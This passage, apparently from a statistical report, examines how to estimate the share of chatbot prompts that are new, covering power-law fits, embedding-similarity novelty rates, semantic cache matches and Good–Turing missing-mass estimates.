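To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the error. They then clustered tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model used the same skill to predict them. Many clusters made sense. For example, one contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

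The researchers did not know how many clusters to ask for, so they tried many values, plotted all the rank-frequency curves together, and measured the slope along their outer edge. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, steeper than the predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Some of the individual curves did not look like clean power laws.

The two slopes are compatible, but this is a weak test, because with an uncertainty of 0.2, any slope from −1.04 to −1.44 would be compatible. The estimate also comes from the slope of a plotted line, without the checks that Clauset and colleagues recommend.

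Michaud and colleagues tested the clustering on a task with a known answer. They trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with *s* = 1.4, then clustered 10,000 examples in the same way. The measured slope was about −1.1. For the distribution of cluster sizes, this means the method gave an *α* of 1.91 when the true value was 1.71. In further simulations, the slope of a single curve depended on the number of clusters and on which ranks they used. The slope of the outer edge of the curves was steadier but still had errors of about 0.2.

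If clustering also made the language model's curve too shallow, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction, but we can't tell from one artificial task whether this happened. The clusters also describe what a small model does with individual tokens from a general collection of text, while a single user request may draw on many such skills.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares Michaud and colleagues' exponent of 1.24 for skills with the exponent for the frequencies of 65,026 topics from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. The rank exponent for topics is 1.23 by regression and 1.24 by maximum likelihood, and the paper calls the agreement strikingly close. The skills estimate has an uncertainty of 0.2, so a match to two decimal places is probably luck. The exponent for topics also rises from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche subjects,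 so one power law does not describe the whole curve. These frequencies reflect what academics publish about, which may differ greatly from what people ask a chatbot.

### Conversation lengths and cited websites

Other claims use conversation data but don't measure kinds of request. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, studied about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to make Anthropic's models produce harmful output. They fitted power laws to the total length of what each person wrote.

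| Conversations | Exponent *α* for length | Effect of doubling the length on the share of conversations at least that long |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmless fifth | 13.8 | Falls by a factor of about 7,000 |
| Middle range | 4.6 | Falls by a factor of about 12 |
| Most harmful fifth | 5.2 | Falls by a factor of about 19 |

The last column follows from the exponents, since the share of conversations of at least a given length falls as length<sup>−(*α* − 1)</sup>. If that share drops by a factor of 7,000 when the length doubles, the distribution has almost no tail, even if a power law describes it. According to Clauset and colleagues, *α* is typically between 2 and 3.

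Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing power law should span several orders of magnitude, and that the lengths do not. They still think the results suggest power-law-like structure, but do not prove it. The conversations also represent ordinary traffic poorly, because all the users were trying to provoke the model.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, plotted the lengths of conversations from ordinary traffic on the Chai chatbot app on 25 October 2022. They drew a power law for whole numbers over the data, scaling it arbitrarily. Judging the fit by eye has the same weakness as looking for a straight line on logarithmic axes.

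The closest properly tested case concerns the websites that AI search tools cite. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) counted how often each website appeared in the answers of several tools on several topics, and applied the simulation test of Clauset and colleagues to each combination of tool and topic. The test rejected a power law in four of 29 valid fits. Even if all 29 distributions were power laws, a threshold of 0.1 would produce about three rejections by chance, so four is not surprising.

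However, some of the samples were small. The method required at least 50 websites, and one combination reached that number only at the 114th response. With so few values, the test can rarely reject a power law, and passing it does not rule out a lognormal. The counts also describe the tools' citations, so they could include many rare websites even if users asked very similar questions.

### Words are not kinds of request

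Most of the evidence for Zipf's law in text about or from language models concerns words or tokens. For *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected more than 61,000 distinct prompts that developers had written into open-source Python programs. They plotted the tokens by frequency and found that the frequencies were more evenly spread than in ordinary writing.

A word-frequency curve cannot show how the prompts divide into kinds, because it ignores which prompt each word came from. Shuffling all the words among the prompts would leave the curve unchanged, even though the requests would no longer make sense. Requests to fix the same bug can contain many different words if each user pastes in different code, and unrelated tasks can share most of their wording.

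In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, using a version of the data that separates what the user wants done from the general phrasing around it. Users settled on a few ways of asking within a handful of conversations, then applied them to a much more varied set of tasks. A curve based on wording could therefore look concentrated even when the tasks are diverse.

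Studies of text written by models are even less relevant to users' prompts, because their exponents depend on how the models were trained and run, although some of these studies test their fits more carefully. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tracked word frequencies as models learned from the output of earlier models. A power law fitted better than a lognormal or an exponential in every generation, according to a standard score for comparing fits. For one model, the rank exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 over ten generations, and the number of distinct words halved. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf’s and Heaps’ Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, found that Zipf's law holds for generated text only within a narrow range of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token.

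### Kinds of request

A limited search found no study that fits a power law to the frequencies of prompt topics and properly tests the fit. One may exist, but for now the claim that these frequencies follow Zipf's law has no good published support.

Published totals allow only a rough check. With 3,000 tasks and *s* = 0.85, Zipf's law would give the most common task 6.2% of conversations and the top ten 21%, compared with 6% and 24% in Anthropic's November 2025 sample from Claude.ai. These figures are fairly close, but *s* was chosen to match the most common task, so only the top-ten share tests the fit. Its gap of three percentage points is larger than sampling error would normally produce in a sample of that size. Many other curves would also come close to both figures, including ones with far fewer rare tasks.

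An analyst with the count for every task could run the full procedure on the same conversations. Repeating it with other ways of dividing the conversations into tasks would show whether the exponent depends on the division.

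## How often a prompt resembles no earlier one

The figures for clusters all depend on how the requests were grouped. An analyst can measure novelty without clusters by comparing each prompt with all earlier ones. The *neighbour novelty rate* is the share of prompts that have no close earlier match.

### Finding the nearest earlier prompt

The analyst embeds every prompt, puts the prompts in order of arrival and finds the most similar earlier prompt for each. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the cosine similarity between prompt *i* and this neighbour, and *τ* is the chosen threshold, then

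neighbour novelty rate = number of prompts with *s*<sub>i</sub> < *τ* ÷ number of prompts.

The first prompt in a sample always counts as new, and those soon after it have few earlier prompts to resemble. An average over the whole sample therefore overstates the current rate of new prompts. A better estimate is the share of prompts from the latest day or week that resemble no earlier prompt.

The share of prompts counted as new also depends on the time gap between the prompts compared. Suppose 500 people submit the same new puzzle on the day it spreads on social media. Only the first of the 500 is new if the analyst compares each prompt with every earlier one, but all 500 are new if the analyst uses only prompts from previous days for comparison.

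Analysts also need a rule for repeats by the same user, because the choice changes the novelty rate. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 60 match nothing earlier, 20 match another user's earlier prompt, and 20 match only an earlier prompt from the same user. The rate is 60% if the analyst keeps every prompt, 75% (60 of 80) if the analyst deletes the same-user repeats, and 80% if the analyst keeps every prompt but compares each one only with other users' prompts.

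Two prompts can each be similar to a third but not to each other, so similarity does not sort prompts into separate clusters. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (Biton and Friedman, 2026) reports such prompts. As a result, the share of prompts counted as new can depend on the order in which they arrive. For example, suppose three prompts have vectors in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°. The middle vector has a cosine of 0.77 with each of the outer two, whose cosine with each other is 0.17. If a prompt is new when its cosine with every earlier prompt is below 0.7, one prompt is new when the middle one arrives first or second, and two are new when it arrives last.

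For large logs, analysts often use a fast approximate search instead of comparing every pair of prompts. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, tested one on 499,000 prompts. It missed the true nearest neighbour about 1% of the time but was 34 times faster than an exact search. A miss can make a prompt look new when it resembles an earlier one, but this error is small compared with the effects of the other choices.

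### The LMArena study

The best-known figure comes from *How Many User Prompts are New?* (2025), in which Dunlap, Lu and colleagues analysed 355,575 comparisons between models made on the Chatbot Arena website from May to December 2024. They embedded the prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and counted two as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging whether both asked for the same thing.

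The researchers compared each prompt with all earlier prompts, with those at least a day older, and with those at least a week older. About 75% of each day's prompts resembled no prompt from a previous day.

The duplicates had three main sources. Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of the data. Visitors also repeated popular test questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In the week of 8 August, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, many people submitted versions of this question and the share of new prompts fell sharply. Some users also put the same prompt to several pairs of models in a row.

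Those back-to-back repeats have little effect on the 75%, because the daily comparison ignores matches from the same day. Greetings would account for only about one in twelve of the prompts with a match, even if nearly every greeting matched an earlier one.

The study gives contradictory results for comparisons with all earlier prompts. It says that 65% of prompts had been "previously seen", but a few sentences later it gives 65% as the percentage of unique prompts. The figure is unusable without the underlying data, as is the study's claim that removing same-day repeats by the same user raises the unique share from 65% to 80%.

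Dunlap and colleagues also compared the prompts with widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that fewer than 1% resembled a benchmark question. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore limited evidence about how models handle what visitors ask.

### Will the rate stay at 70 to 80%?

The share of prompts that were new fell at first as earlier prompts accumulated, then levelled off at around 70 to 80%. Dunlap and colleagues call this an equilibrium and expect it to last. But if the mix of prompts and the threshold stay fixed, the share must eventually fall towards zero.

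To see why, divide the space of embeddings into *N* regions, each small enough that any two prompts in it count as similar. A prompt can be new only if no earlier prompt landed in its region. For a region with probability *p*, the chance that *t* prompts all miss it and the next one lands in it is *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Whatever the value of *p*, this is at most 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. Adding up all the regions gives

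expected novelty rate after *t* prompts ≤ *N* / (e*t*).

Berend and Kontorovich prove a bound of this form. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) shows that the rate also tends to zero in a much wider class of spaces, including some that no finite number of small regions can cover.

The bound allows the novelty rate to decline very slowly. If covering the space takes 10 million regions, the bound guarantees a rate below 5% only after about 74 million prompts, roughly 200 times the 355,575 in the LMArena study. At 355,575 prompts, the bound is still above 100%, so it doesn't limit the rate at all.

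A slowly declining rate can easily look constant. Suppose the rate is 80% after 45,000 prompts and is proportional to *t*<sup>−0.06</sup>, where *t* is the number of prompts so far. It would be 74% after 180,000 prompts and 71% after 355,575. All these values lie within the reported range, and daily fluctuations could hide a fall of three points over the second half of the study. After 45 million prompts, the rate would be 53%.

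Changing traffic could also keep the rate from falling. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena by outside researchers, found that Russian rose from 8.8% of prompts in April 2024 to 15.7% in December. A question already asked in English may count as new in Russian if the embedding model places the two versions far apart. New users and new events have a similar effect. If these changes explain the plateau, its height depends on how quickly the traffic changes and could rise or fall.

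An analyst could test these explanations by shuffling the same prompts into random order, which removes any change over time, and recalculating the rate. If the shuffled rate also levels off at 70 to 80%, a slow decline is enough to explain the plateau. If it falls well below the original rate, changing traffic is probably keeping the original rate high.

The decline was easy to see in another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kulkarni and colleagues took 579,753 distinct opening prompts from it and stored some of the earlier ones to compare with later ones. When they raised the storage limit from 10% to 30% of the collection, the share of later prompts without a match fell from about 22% to 12%. They used a different embedding model and a looser threshold than the LMArena study, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable, but their rate had clearly not leveled off.

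### How the threshold changes the rate

Raising the threshold can never lower the novelty rate, because a prompt with no neighbour above 0.7 has none above 0.8 either. Biton and Friedman use a common embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with cosine thresholds meant to catch near-duplicates (0.88), prompts with roughly the same meaning (0.75), and prompts on a related topic (0.60). A novelty rate at 0.60 is therefore closer to a rate of new topics than a rate of new questions.

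These thresholds don't carry over to other embedding models. With MiniLM, two random prompts have an average cosine similarity close to 0. With gte-base, Kulkarni and colleagues found averages of 0.69 to 0.76 in their three collections. When they applied a MiniLM threshold of 0.55 to gte-base, every prompt had a match, so the novelty rate was zero. LMArena's threshold of 0.7 would be about as uninformative with gte-base, since unrelated prompts often reach it.

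They then set each model's threshold at its own median similarity between nearest neighbours. With storage for 10% of each collection, 43% of the LMSYS prompts still had no match under MiniLM, compared with 24% under gte-base. The difference was reversed for questions from the website Quora, where 40% had no match under MiniLM and 45% had none under gte-base.

Papers also report thresholds on different scales. For vectors of length 1,

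cosine = 1 − *d*²/2,

where *d* is the distance between them. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.60 if it is a distance, as in Biton and Friedman, and 0.55 if it is a squared distance, as in Kulkarni and colleagues.

Other counts from Chatbot Arena show how much the rule for counting a prompt as a repeat matters. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) looked for prompts with nearly identical wording. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a filter that keeps only a limited number of exact copies of the most frequent prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to the researchers' own models.

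| Study | What counted as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Nearly identical wording, in comparisons of Llama 3 with other top models | About 9% of prompts |
| LMArena | Surplus exact copies of the most frequent prompts | About 10% of votes |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Duplicates that the researchers removed, monthly average | 20.14% of prompts |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Exact recurrence in January 2025 | 7.3% of December's prompts |
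| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Recurrence in January 2025, including cosines above 0.95 | 9% of December's prompts |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Cosine of at least 0.7 with a prompt from a previous day | About 25% of prompts |

The gap between 20% and 9% suggests that many duplicates arrive close together, as they would when one user submits the same prompt repeatedly. The two December figures give the share of old prompts that came back, whereas a novelty rate is the share of later prompts that had no earlier match.

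A stricter threshold does not guarantee a higher novelty rate when the samples differ. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) stored the first half of each log and searched it for matches to prompts in the second half, using MiniLM and a threshold of 0.8. They found matches for 68% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts and 40% of WildChat prompts, so the novelty rates were 32% and 60%.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same website as the LMArena data, but its rate is less than half of LMArena's 75%. The different embedding models may explain part of this. Exact copies probably explain more, because Cheema and colleagues found many identical prompts in both logs and did not apply a time gap.

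### Similar prompts that need different answers

No similarity threshold cleanly separates old questions from new ones. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily.

Negation is a common cause of false matches. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between a long sentence about research grants and a version with two added words that barely changed it. Negating one of the sentences raised the cosine to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple negation test. An analyst who relied on similarity could therefore miss a request for the opposite of an earlier one.

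Embedding models also struggle with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 of them could match texts by their numerical details. Average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. A question about taking 400 mg of ibuprofen at once may therefore have nearly the same embedding as one about taking 4,000 mg. The first is an ordinary dose, but the second exceeds the daily maximum, so a language model that gave both users the same answer could cause serious harm.

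A new task can look like a repeat when it comes in a long, familiar template. Kulkarni and colleagues found LMSYS prompts with almost identical embeddings because they shared pages of instructions, even though the material after the instructions differed.

Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but counts more repeated questions as new. Cheema and colleagues tested this on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a threshold of 0.70, about 90% of the matches were real duplicates. At 0.97, this rose to 97% with one of the models they used to check matches, but the system found only about a fifth of the real duplicates and would have counted the rest as new.

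If people check a sample of the results, the analyst can correct for both errors. Let *R* be the measured rate, *a* the share of matched prompts that are really new, and *b* the share of unmatched prompts that repeat an earlier one. Then

corrected rate = *R*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *R*)*a*.

The corrected rate is 77.5% when *R* is 75%, *a* is 40% and *b* is 10%, because the errors nearly cancel. With the same *R*, it is 55% when *a* is 10% and *b* is 30%. The LMArena study reports neither error rate. Measuring *b* is harder than measuring *a*, because a reviewer has to search the earlier prompts for a repeat that the embedding model missed.

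### Matches in semantic caches

Companies can save some of the cost of running a model by using a *semantic cache*, which stores earlier prompts with their answers and reuses an answer when a new prompt is similar enough. The cache's *hit rate* is the share of prompts for which it finds a match. The share without a match can exceed the novelty rate, because a cache with limited space discards old prompts and can miss a repeat.

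Cache studies often count a match even when the stored answer would be wrong for the new prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model judge whether a complete answer to the stored LMSYS prompt would also fully answer the new one. With the MiniLM threshold of 0.55, the caches found matches for 51% to 57% of prompts, but the judge approved only 3% to 4% of the matches it checked. Even among the closest tenth of these matches, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.95, it approved only 8.9%. The judge was a small model, and no person checked its decisions. The researchers had also removed exact duplicate prompts, whose answers would have been the easiest to reuse.

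*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same problem with a different embedding model. It used LMArena prompts that cache researchers had already sorted into groups with interchangeable answers. At a cosine threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of the matches joined prompts from different groups. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) used generated shopping instructions that had the same structure but different details, such as the item or price. Every match that a standard semantic cache made was wrong.

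Some newer caches adjust their matching rules to keep errors below a limit. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) compared two of them on an LMArena benchmark, with an error limit of 0.5% and the same embedding model that Dunlap and colleagues used. One had a hit rate of 11% and the other 35%, so treating the remaining prompts as new would give novelty rates of 89% and 65% for the same data. Neither is the novelty rate of natural traffic, because researchers built the benchmark to test caches.

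Two prompts must also be more alike to share an answer than to count as the same kind of request. Two programmers who paste in different faulty code need different answers, but the same guidance to the model may cover both. A low rate of reusable answers therefore doesn't show that a developer has failed to anticipate most requests.

### New web searches

Google has published a similar figure for much longer. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), the company said 25% of searches were new in 2007 and 15% in 2013, then repeated the 15% figure several times up to 2022. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* quotes a reporter's notes of a later talk, in which Google's John Mueller said the share was still around 15% whenever Google recalculated it, although he had expected AI to raise it.

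Google doesn't explain in these statements how it decides that a search is new. If it compares exact wording, a small spelling change could make a search count as new. Exact matching would normally give a higher rate than matching by similar meaning, yet Google's 15% is far below LMArena's 75%. Searches are usually shorter than prompts, and Google can compare them with a much larger history. With billions of searches a day, 15% still means at least hundreds of millions of new ones.

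Google's figures somewhat support LMArena's forecast, since they suggest a novelty rate can stay roughly level for years in real traffic. Mueller's explanation was that life keeps changing, which is consistent with the mathematics because a fixed mix of searches would eventually run out of new ones. But Google's rate had earlier fallen from 25% to 15%, so a rate can drop substantially before it levels off.

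### Repeated tokens are not repeated requests

Some cache statistics count text repeated within a conversation and don't measure whether anyone has made the request before. At each step of a task, a coding agent's software sends the model the conversation so far, plus any new material. A provider can save work by storing the results of processing the earlier tokens.

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, analysed 665,453 steps from sessions with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. New text from users or tools made up 16.0% of the tokens that the models had to process because the provider had no stored results for them. The rest came from earlier context or the model's own output. In steps that began with a user message, the share of new text was 2.9%.

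If a user adds a 100-token request to a 50,000-token session, new text makes up about 0.2% of the input, even if the entire request is original.

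## New clusters as the sample grows

The discovery curve plots the number of distinct clusters against the number of requests sampled. It climbs steeply at first because nearly every early request starts a new cluster. It then flattens, and its slope at the end is the current rate of new clusters. An analyst can estimate that slope from the number of clusters that contain only one request.

### Drawing the curve

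The order of the requests affects the curve of cluster count against sample size. If fifty people ask about a new film on the last day of sampling, the curve may jump at the end. Analysts therefore often shuffle the sample many times and average the curves to remove the effect of order.

A formula gives nearly the same average without any shuffling. If the full sample has *n* requests and cluster *j* has *N*<sub>j</sub> of them, a random subsample of *m* requests misses that cluster with a probability of about (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*N*<sub>j</sub></sup>. Therefore

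expected clusters in *m* requests ≈ sum over all clusters of [1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>*N*<sub>j</sub></sup>].

If the invented sample of 10,000 requests were shuffled, the first 5,000 would miss about half of the 1,200 singletons, a quarter of the 240 clusters of two, and an eighth of the 112 clusters of three, for a total of about 674 clusters. They would also miss at most 28 of the larger clusters. The first 5,000 requests would therefore contain about 1,300 of the 2,000 clusters, and the second 5,000 would add about 700.

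Over the whole sample, 20% of requests opened a new cluster, but over the second half only about 14% did. The rate for the next request is lower than both figures because the curve keeps flattening.

### Heaps' law

If the cluster probabilities follow Zipf's law with an exponent *s* above 1, the number of distinct clusters after *n* requests grows as

*V*(*n*) ≈ *K* × *n*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* = 1/*s*,

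where *K* is a constant. This is Heaps' law, after Harold Heaps, who described it for the number of different words in a growing collection of text.

The exponent follows from each cluster's expected count. A cluster at rank *r* has probability *C* × *r*<sup>−*s*</sup>, so its expected count in *n* requests is *nC* × *r*<sup>−*s*</sup>. This count is at least one for every rank up to *R* = (*nC*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>, and most of those clusters will have appeared. Each rarer cluster has a small chance of appearing, but together they add roughly *R*/(*s* − 1) more. The total number of clusters seen is therefore proportional to *R*, which grows as *n*<sup>1/*s*</sup>.

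If *s* is 1 or below, the probabilities of infinitely many clusters would add up to infinity, so Zipf's law can hold only for a finite number of clusters. The rough fit to Claude tasks, with *s* = 0.85, falls in this range. With a finite number of clusters, the curve eventually levels off because there are no new ones left to find.

The novelty rate is the slope of the curve:

novelty rate ≈ *aK* × *n*<sup>*a* − 1</sup> = *a* × *V*(*n*)/*n*.

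The small clusters in the invented sample match a Heaps exponent of 0.6, which gives the following curve.

| Requests | Distinct clusters | Novelty rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 126 (too high, since it exceeds the number of requests) | 76% |
| 1,000 | 502 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 12% |

The first row shows that Heaps' law is an approximation for large samples. Between the other two rows, ten times as many requests produce four times as many clusters, and the novelty rate falls by 60%. Under the law, the number of clusters grows without limit, but the chance that the next request opens a new one falls towards zero.

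Kalai and Vempala (2024) remark in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that with power-law data, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as datasets grow. For requests, the entities are clusters. In the table, 60% of clusters are singletons at both 1,000 and 10,000 requests, but the share of requests that are singletons falls from 30% to 12%. The novelty rate can therefore fall while the proportion of singleton clusters stays constant.

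### Leaving out one request at a time

A Heaps' law exponent estimated from common clusters can be wrong for rare ones. The earlier fit to the sample's 144 largest clusters gave *s* = 1.11, or *a* = 0.9. With that exponent, Heaps' law would give a novelty rate of 0.9 × 2,000/10,000 = 18%.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, avoids this problem. As the section on sampling explained, a request that arrives last opens a new cluster only if it is a singleton. Leaving out each request in turn gives *n* trials of this kind, and the number that find a new cluster is the number of singletons, *n*<sub>1</sub>. Therefore

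estimated missing mass = *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n* = 1,200/10,000 = 12%.

This is also the average height of the last step in the shuffled discovery curve, because removing a random request removes a cluster only when that request is a singleton.

The algebra shows why the estimate works. A cluster with probability *p* is a singleton when exactly one of the *n* requests falls in it, which happens with probability *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>. Adding this up over all clusters and dividing by *n* gives

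expected value of *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n* = sum of *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The right-hand side is the probability that a request belongs to a cluster that *n* − 1 other requests all missed. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, use this identity to calculate the size of the estimate's errors. On average, the estimate is slightly too high because it compares each request with *n* − 1 others instead of *n*. This average excess is at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points in the example.

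For the fifteen answers about oil producers in the first section, three singletons give an estimate of 3/15 = 20%. The true missing mass was 21%, but with such a small sample, the estimate was this close partly by luck.

The derivation requires independent requests, a fixed mix of traffic and a correct count of singletons. It works for any rank-frequency curve, whether the clusters follow a power law, a lognormal or no named distribution, and for a finite or infinite number of clusters.

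### How large the error can be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to facts in training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. Their argument uses a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With a probability of at least 1 − *γ*,

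|missing mass − *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*| ≤ 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*).

For 95% confidence, *γ* is 0.05 and ln(4/*γ*) is 4.38. With 10,000 requests, the right-hand side is 0.0001 + 2.42 × 0.0209, or about 5.1 percentage points. The guaranteed range for the invented sample is therefore 6.9% to 17.1%, which excludes the 18% from Heaps' law.

The proof combines three facts. The average estimate and the average missing mass differ by at most 1/*n*. The missing mass is rarely far from its average. The estimate is also rarely far from its average, because changing one request can change the number of singletons by at most two. For example, moving one request from a pair into a cluster of its own makes both requests singletons.

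The guarantee has a wide margin because it holds for every possible distribution. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 257,000 independent requests. The guarantee also helps little with very rare events. If a sample of 10,000 requests had no singletons, the estimate would be zero, but the guarantee would still allow a missing mass of 5%.

The typical error is much smaller. For large samples, Rajaraman and colleagues give the average squared error as approximately

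[2*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n* + (*n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*)(1 − *n*<sub>1</sub>/*n*)] / *n*,

where *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number of clusters with two requests. Strictly, the formula uses the average values of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> over many samples, but an analyst can put in the observed counts. The invented sample gives (0.048 + 0.1056)/10,000, and the square root is 0.39 percentage points. A rough 95% range is twice that on either side, from 11.2% to 12.8%.

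*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that this error is largest when all clusters are equally common and there are about 1.17 times as many clusters as requests in the sample. Even for this distribution, which has no heavy tail, the typical error with 10,000 requests is only 0.78 percentage points.

### Errors that the formulas leave out

Both ranges assume that the analyst has counted the singletons correctly. The table applies some faults from earlier sections to the invented sample.

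| What happens to the count | Requests counted as new | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1,200 | 12% |
| Judges find that 30% of singletons match another request | 840 | 8.4% |
| The labeller uses four synonyms for each kind | About 1,750 | 17.5% |
| A filter removes clusters with fewer than four requests | 0 | 0% |

The spread from 0% to 17.5% is much wider than the statistical error, and a larger sample would not fix it.

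False singletons distort the estimate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a labelling model wrongly gives 1% of requests a unique label. In the invented sample, this adds about 100 singletons and raises the estimate from 12% to about 13%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the estimate would be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests, so the estimate never falls below about 1% and the discovery curve keeps climbing, even after every real kind of request has appeared.

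Some requests are too vague to label. Kalai and colleagues had a similar difficulty with training examples in which the response is "I don't know", and treated them all as one item so that together they could add at most one singleton. An analyst could likewise put blank or unintelligible requests into a single cluster and report its share separately.

Privacy filters cause the opposite error. According to the notes to *Economic primitives*, Anthropic removes from its results any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. For clusters that its software builds from users' requests, the minimums are 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of request that makes up one in 2,500 would have about 400 examples, too few to be published. The filters also remove every cluster seen only once, so a Good–Turing estimate based on the published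 clusters would always be zero.

A company could avoid this by counting the clusters with one, two and three conversations before applying the filter, then releasing only those three totals. They would be enough to compute the Good–Turing estimate and its typical error, without revealing what anyone wrote.

### False species in microbial ecology

Microbiologists had the same problem when they began to count bacterial species by their DNA. They sequence many short stretches of DNA from a sample of soil or seawater, group similar sequences and treat each group roughly as a species. Sequencing machines sometimes misread a letter, and a misread sequence from a common bacterium can end up in a group of its own. These false singletons made rare species look far more numerous than they were. Deeper sequencing of the same sample produced more errors, and so more apparent species. Researchers discovered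 the problem when they sequenced a single known strain and got many groups.

One remedy was to run the whole procedure on mixtures of known bacteria and count the false groups it created. Researchers can do the same for requests by adding invented requests of known kinds to the sample, as described earlier for Clio.

Microbiologists also wrote software that models the errors. A rare sequence that differs by one letter from a very common one is probably a misreading, while a rare sequence unlike any other is more likely to be real. The same logic applies to labels. If 1% of labels are wrong, a cluster of 500 requests produces five false singletons on average, and a cluster of three produces 0.03. Reviewers should therefore start with the singletons that closely resemble a large cluster. However, a request that differs from a common one by a single important word, such as "not", would also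 look like an error.

Some researchers discarded every singleton. This removes the false ones and can be reasonable when the aim is to describe common species, but it also removes the real singletons, which Good–Turing estimation depends on.

Ecologists have also estimated the true number of singletons from groups with two or more members, which errors affect less. For any distribution, the average counts in a large sample satisfy, to a close approximation,

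*n*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 2*n*<sub>2</sub>² / (3*n*<sub>3</sub>),

where *n*<sub>3</sub> is the number of clusters with three requests. With 240 clusters of two and 112 of three, the invented sample should have at least about 343 true singletons, and so a missing mass of at least 3.4%. If the analyst also assumes that the tail follows a power law, the two counts imply *a* = 2 − 3*n*<sub>3</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub> = 0.6 and

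*n*<sub>1</sub> = 2*n*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − *a*) = 480/0.4 = 1,200.

The gap between 343 and 1,200 comes entirely from the assumption about the tail. Good–Turing doesn't require assuming a power law when the singletons are reliable, but an analyst who can't trust them has to assume something about the distribution or accept a weak lower limit. Checking a few hundred singletons by hand is probably better than either.

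### Counting users as well as requests

Repeat users can hide novelty even when every label is right, so an analyst should record both how many requests each cluster contains and how many people sent them.

With both numbers, the analyst can leave out one user at a time instead of one request. A user's requests would have been new to everyone else's sample if nobody else had asked for anything in the same clusters. Adding these up over all users gives

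share of a new user's requests in unseen clusters ≈ requests in clusters with only one user ÷ *n*.

In the earlier example, 150 of the 240 clusters of two each came from a single user. Adding their 300 requests to the 1,200 singletons gives 1,500. If every larger cluster has at least two users, the estimate is 15%, compared with 12% when the analyst leaves out one request at a time. The 12% estimate covers traffic in which people may repeat their own requests, while the 15% estimate covers requests from someone who was not in the sample. A larger cluster that came from one user, such as the thirteen stories about Meredith Lexington, would raise the 15% further.

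Dividing by users gives a different rate. If 2,500 people sent the 10,000 requests, the 1,350 clusters with a single user amount to 0.54 per person. A developer who adds 1,000 similar users can expect about one new cluster for every two users at first, and fewer later as the new users' requests overlap with one another.

Repeats also invalidate the error ranges, which assume independent requests. A simple solution is to keep one randomly chosen request from each user. With 2,500 users, McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee would then widen from 5 percentage points either way to about 10. This changes what is being measured, because every user counts equally, however many requests they send.

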